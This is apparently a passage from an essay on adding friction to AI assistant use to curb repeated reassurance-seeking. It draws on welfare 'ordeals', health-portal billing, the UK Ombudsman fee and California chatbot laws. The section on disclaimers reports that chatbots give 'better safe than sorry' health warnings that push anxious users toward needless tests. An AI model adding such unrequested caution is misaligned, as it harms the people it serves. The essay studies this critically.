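In the simple model, a person asks when a question's value, *q* × *B*, exceeds the consultation cost, ignoring the hidden cost, *h*. Added friction helps if it mostly deters questions whose hidden cost exceeds their value. It also has to be small for the questions she still asks, because she faces it on every one of them.

Suppose each of the ten questions in the original example now takes 3 units of effort. She drops the four least valuable.

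| | Questions asked | Total benefit | Effort | Hidden cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* is 4, no friction | 10 | 242 | 0 | 40 | 202 |
| *h* is 4, friction of 3 | 6 | 235 | 18 | 24 | 193 |
| *h* is 10, no friction | 10 | 242 | 0 | 100 | 142 |
| *h* is 10, friction of 3 | 6 | 235 | 18 | 60 | 157 |

When *h* is 4, dropping the four poor questions saves 16 in hidden cost and loses 7 in benefit, but the other six now take 18 in added effort, so she ends up worse off. When *h* is 10, the saving is large enough to outweigh the lost benefit and the effort. Friction on only the four poor questions would help in both cases, because she would drop them and make no extra effort.

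All this assumes the person asking knows what their questions are worth. Suppose a man with a tight chest thinks asking is worth 5 when it is really worth 60, and a woman asking about her mole for the ninth time thinks the answer is worth 30 when it will do her more harm than good. Friction of 10 would stop the man from asking but not the woman.

### Ordeals

Economists have studied deliberate friction mostly in welfare and health care. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) call it an *ordeal*, a burden with no value in itself that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. In their example, one person would gain 100 units from a payment and another only 10. If applying takes 11 units of effort, only the first applies. Suppose each payment costs taxpayers 50. Without the ordeal, the programme spends 100 to produce 110, a net gain of 10.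 With it, the programme spends 50 to produce 89, after subtracting the applicant's effort, and the net gain is 39. Ordeals sort people better when the effort is hardest on those who need the benefit least.

In a trial in Kenya, requiring a small errand reduced waste of a free health product without reducing its use. J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* describes how researchers offered 1,118 parents of infants chlorine to treat their drinking water. Some could buy it at half price, some got free bottles, and some got monthly vouchers for free bottles, which they had to redeem at a shop or clinic. A few months later, 12% of the half-price group had chlorine in their water, compared with 34% of those given free bottles. The voucher group did as well as the free group, although it redeemed only 40% of its vouchers. The errand screened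 out an estimated 88% of households that would have taken free bottles without using them, and poorer families were more likely to redeem their vouchers.

American evidence is less favourable. Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) studied closures of the government offices that help people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%. Suppose 50 of every 100 applicants used to qualify. After the closures, 90 would apply and 42 would qualify, so eight of the ten missing applicants seem to have had a good claim. Some of those eight may instead have applied without help and been turned down. The losses were largest among people with little education.

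In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025), Shepard and Wagner found that one extra step in enrolling for health insurance cut enrolment by 33%. The step was more likely to exclude people who were young, healthy or poor. In an earlier version of the study, *Reducing Ordeals through Automatic Enrollment* (2023), they estimated that it deterred as many people as a 57% rise in premiums. Healthy people gain less from insurance, but they also cost less to insure, so keeping them out saves little. Adding a step to using an assistant could likewise achieve little if most trivial questions come from calm people whom the answers don't harm.

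Waiting can also be hardest on the people who most need help. Zeckhauser mentions a very sick single parent with three small children, and an hourly worker who loses pay. In Canada, some patients waiting for eating disorder treatment dropped out as the queue lengthened, including some with the riskiest histories. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the theory's prediction can reverse when an ordeal takes mental effort rather than time, because it then deters people who find forms difficult.

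That may be why the Kenyan errand worked and the disability applications didn't. Any parent can carry a voucher to a shop, but illness and poor schooling make a long form harder to complete. Making an assistant's users wait briefly is more like the errand, while making them answer "Why do you need to know this?" is more like the form. *Ethics of economic ordeals* also asks whether some burdens, such as humiliation, are wrong to impose even if they achieve their purpose. Embarrassment is one of the old burdens of seeking advice that nobody should want back.

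### Break reminders

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough to include some general-purpose assistants. Operators must show a notice to users they know are minors at least every three hours of continuing conversation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the notice must suggest a break and say that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier draft would have required regular notices for everyone.

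OpenAI added pop-up break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT offers wellness checks for long chat sessions*, they read "is this a good time for a break?" and users can dismiss them.

A reminder interrupts someone who has lost track of time and adds a click for everyone else. But it depends on session length, so it would miss the man who asked about his headache on forty evenings, never for long. Someone could ask the same question sixty times in a day, for two minutes each time, without reaching three hours. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes, may be better signs of dependence than session length. When OpenAI introduced its reminders, it said that it measures success by return visits rather than time spent, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI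 updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), so the man's forty visits would count as a success.

The "not human" part of the notice could even deepen the distress of someone who came to the chatbot because they were lonely, according to researchers quoted in University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, repeals SB 243's provisions for minors and replaces them with new duties, most of which start in July 2027. Operators will have to determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. They must also turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default for children. Turning off memory may make a companion chatbot less absorbing, but it also prevents the chatbot from detecting that a child has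 asked the same frightened question every night for a month.

### Changing the answer to a repeated question

An assistant that can see someone repeatedly asking for reassurance could point this out and decline to reassure them again. The main reason to expect this to help is that therapists do much the same, but they first explain the plan and get the patient's agreement. An assistant could also get agreement first, by letting someone who worries about a mole decide, while she is calm, that it should answer her questions about the mole once and then remind her of that decision.

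An assistant that declines to answer a repeated health question could miss a change in the person's condition. Guo and colleagues tested chatbots with a question from someone whose chest pain had been judged harmless more than 20 times. Reassuring this person again may do more harm than good, but the next pain could still be a heart attack. So the assistant should ask whether this pain is different before it declines to repeat the reassurance, and give urgent advice if it is.

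The tone of a reassurance limit matters too, because a user who feels rejected or manipulated by it can open a rival assistant within seconds. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. When an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and left.

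Base rates, meaning how common an illness is among people like the user, improve an answer without making it harder to get. Someone who reads that almost nobody with her headache has a brain tumour has less reason to search further. But the figure has to fit the case, because a rate for all headaches would falsely reassure the student whose headache was sudden and extreme. A person with health anxiety may also read "one in a thousand" and ask how she knows she isn't the one, so base rates probably do more to prevent escalation than to stop repeated requests for reassurance.

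### Handing over and cutting off

Some problems need a person's help. SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also report the number of referrals each year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Under Adam's Law, if a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

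A crisis line answers at once, but a doctor may not. Taking a long-running problem to a doctor, such as forty evenings of headaches, also adds work for someone who is already busy. AJMC (2026) reports that American patients' messages to their doctors rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, without replacing office visits. A one-page summary of the headaches would limit the extra work.

Usage limits are blunter. Adam's Law will impose time limits on minors, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The best evidence for limiting adults' use is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness, but those participants had volunteered. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user describes having a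 panic attack after waking to find the site down. A hard cut-off could cause the same panic in the people it is meant to protect. A daily cap on questions would also restrict someone who checks the carbohydrate in every meal as much as someone who keeps asking about a harmless mole.

### Disclaimers and too much caution

Most assistants display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that line alone or a set of cards about specific risks, each with an example of a poor reply to a health question. The cards appeared for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate each one's importance. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

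The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants became less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, where over-reliance may be harder to notice.

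Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the answers too much. The study measured attitudes immediately after the warnings, not whether anyone followed good advice or rejected bad advice, so it can't show whether the new level of trust was better. It also can't show what the usual disclaimer achieves, because everyone in the comparison group saw it. Zhou and colleagues cite research on *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own guess first. This friction can reduce over-reliance, though the effect varies with the task and the person.

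Warnings inside the answer can also do harm. Guo and colleagues argue that a "better safe than sorry" reply can lead an anxious person to unnecessary tests, extra clinic visits that risk infection, or avoidance of harmless foods. They suspect that companies include such warnings partly to reduce their own legal risk, which would mean sacrificing vulnerable people's peace of mind. Their argument is stronger than their small test of chatbots, in which one of the question writers also labelled the answers.

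Assistants also have a reason to keep some caution, because participants in the Bean trial tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were, with or without a chatbot. If an assistant suggested a doctor less readily, an anxious user might worry less, but a complacent one might stay at home with a bleed around the brain. A warning is most useful when it names the particular sign that would change the advice. "See a doctor if you are concerned" fails both users because it makes the decision depend on how worried they already are.

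### Hospitals that billed for messages

Some American hospitals have begun charging for advice that patients had been getting free. In August 2023, the Mayo Clinic began warning patients that they might have to pay for a message. Axios' *Billing patients to email docs eased provider workloads* (2025) explains that clinicians could bill for new or multiple concerns that took more than five minutes, but not for follow-up messages within a week of a visit.

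Over the next six months, patients sent 8.8% fewer requests for medical advice than in the same months a year earlier. HealthDay's *Modest Decline Seen in Portal Messaging With Billing Implementation* (2024) reports that Mayo billed only 0.3% of messages, so the notice must have deterred far more people than actual bills did. Patients who stopped at the notice were no more likely to use emergency services in the next seven days than those who sent their message. That is mildly reassuring, but patients chose whether to send their message, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and seven days is too short to show the harm from missing something like a mole that needed a biopsy.

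The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had introduced a similar notice in November 2021. Holmgren, Grouse and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Secure Messaging After Implementation of Billing E-Visits by Demographic Group*, found that total messages fell by only 2.0%, which could be due to chance, but that some changes within that total were larger.

| Patients | Change in weekly messages (%) |
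|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 49 | −10.3 |
| Aged 66 to 80 | +6.2 |
| Latinx | −5.3 |
| Asian | −5.1 |
| On Medicaid | −0.7 |
| Self-paying and other | −14.4 |

The fall in messages from self-paying patients fits the worry that cost deters those who can least afford it, though their weekly numbers had been erratic before the change. The flat figure for Medicaid patients is evidence against that worry. Neither hospital had a comparison group, and patient messages were rising nationally, so the notices may have deterred more people than these figures suggest. Neither study shows whether the messages patients stopped sending were the trivial ones.

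### The Ombudsman's £250 fee

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, but since April 2025 it has charged professional representatives, the firms that bring complaints for a share of the award. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026) gives the fee as £250 for each case after the first ten in a financial year.

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received 68,400 cases in the last quarter of 2024 and 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025. Complaints about commission on car loans, which dropped from 14,400 to 400, account for 14,000 of the 21,100 fall. The financial regulator had paused the handling of those complaints and announced plans for a compensation scheme, so people had little reason to take them to the ombudsman, whether or not there was a fee.

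Without them, cases fell 13%, from 54,000 to 46,900. Complaints about irresponsible and unaffordable lending, which representatives often bring, fell by 8,400, more than that entire drop. The fee is a plausible cause, since it could make weak cases unprofitable. Representatives also withdrew or abandoned a smaller share of their cases, 19% compared with over a third in the previous financial year, which is what we would expect if the fee deterred weak cases. But this could also be because newer cases have had less time to be dropped, or because the mix of complaints had changed.

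The timing also makes the fee's effect harder to judge. Representatives, including friends and relatives, brought 30,800 cases in the fee's first three months and 9,900 in the next three. Firms may have sent many of the 30,800 before the fee began, or the later fall may have been due more to car loans than to the fee. To separate the fee's effect from that of car loans, researchers could leave out those cases and compare firms that bring hundreds of cases with firms that bring fewer than ten and pay nothing.

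Cases that consumers brought themselves rose by about 29% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from 37,200 to 48,100, according to figures the Financial Ombudsman Service published in July. Some of these people would probably have used a firm to bring their case before, and they now keep the whole award.

### Friction for everyone or help for a few

Mayo showed its notice to every patient who opened a message, while the Ombudsman charges its fee only to those who send cases in bulk, not to consumers or small users. The developer of an AI assistant can likewise add friction for everyone or only for some users. Adding it for everyone requires no record of what anyone has asked and doesn't imply that any particular person has a problem. But it makes thousands of ordinary questions harder to ask in order to discourage a few harmful ones, and people caught in a loop of asking are among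 the least likely to give up.

Message volume alone is a poor way to find those few. *Use of and Medical Decision-Making in Portal Messages Among Patients* grouped 7,653 people with type 2 diabetes by how often they messaged their clinic. Those who wrote most were more likely to be prescribed insulin than those who wrote least (72.4% compared with 50.5%), but less likely to have poorly controlled blood sugar. A cap on messages would have most affected people who had demanding treatment and were managing it fairly well.

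Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers targeted safeguards to blanket restrictions, which can cut children off from useful tools. Guo and colleagues would object to targeting based on a user's psychiatric history. They don't want people to give AI companies such details, and they think an assistant should avoid alarming any user needlessly.

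Friction that increases with repetition avoids some of this conflict. The assistant could answer the first three questions about a worry at once, then wait five minutes before answering the fourth and ten before the fifth. This would roughly restore the limit that a patient friend used to provide. Before each delay, the assistant would check whether anything had changed, so that someone with a new symptom would not have to wait. It would need to keep a short-lived count of similar questions, but not to diagnose the person. Someone delayed by mistake would lose a few minutes.

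A five-minute delay might not help, because the person could spend the time asking another assistant. A trial would have to offer the delay to a random half of the people who want to ask less, then track both groups' anxiety, doctor's visits and use of all other sources for at least a few weeks. With only the first assistant's records, researchers could mistake a switch to other assistants for a drop in questions.
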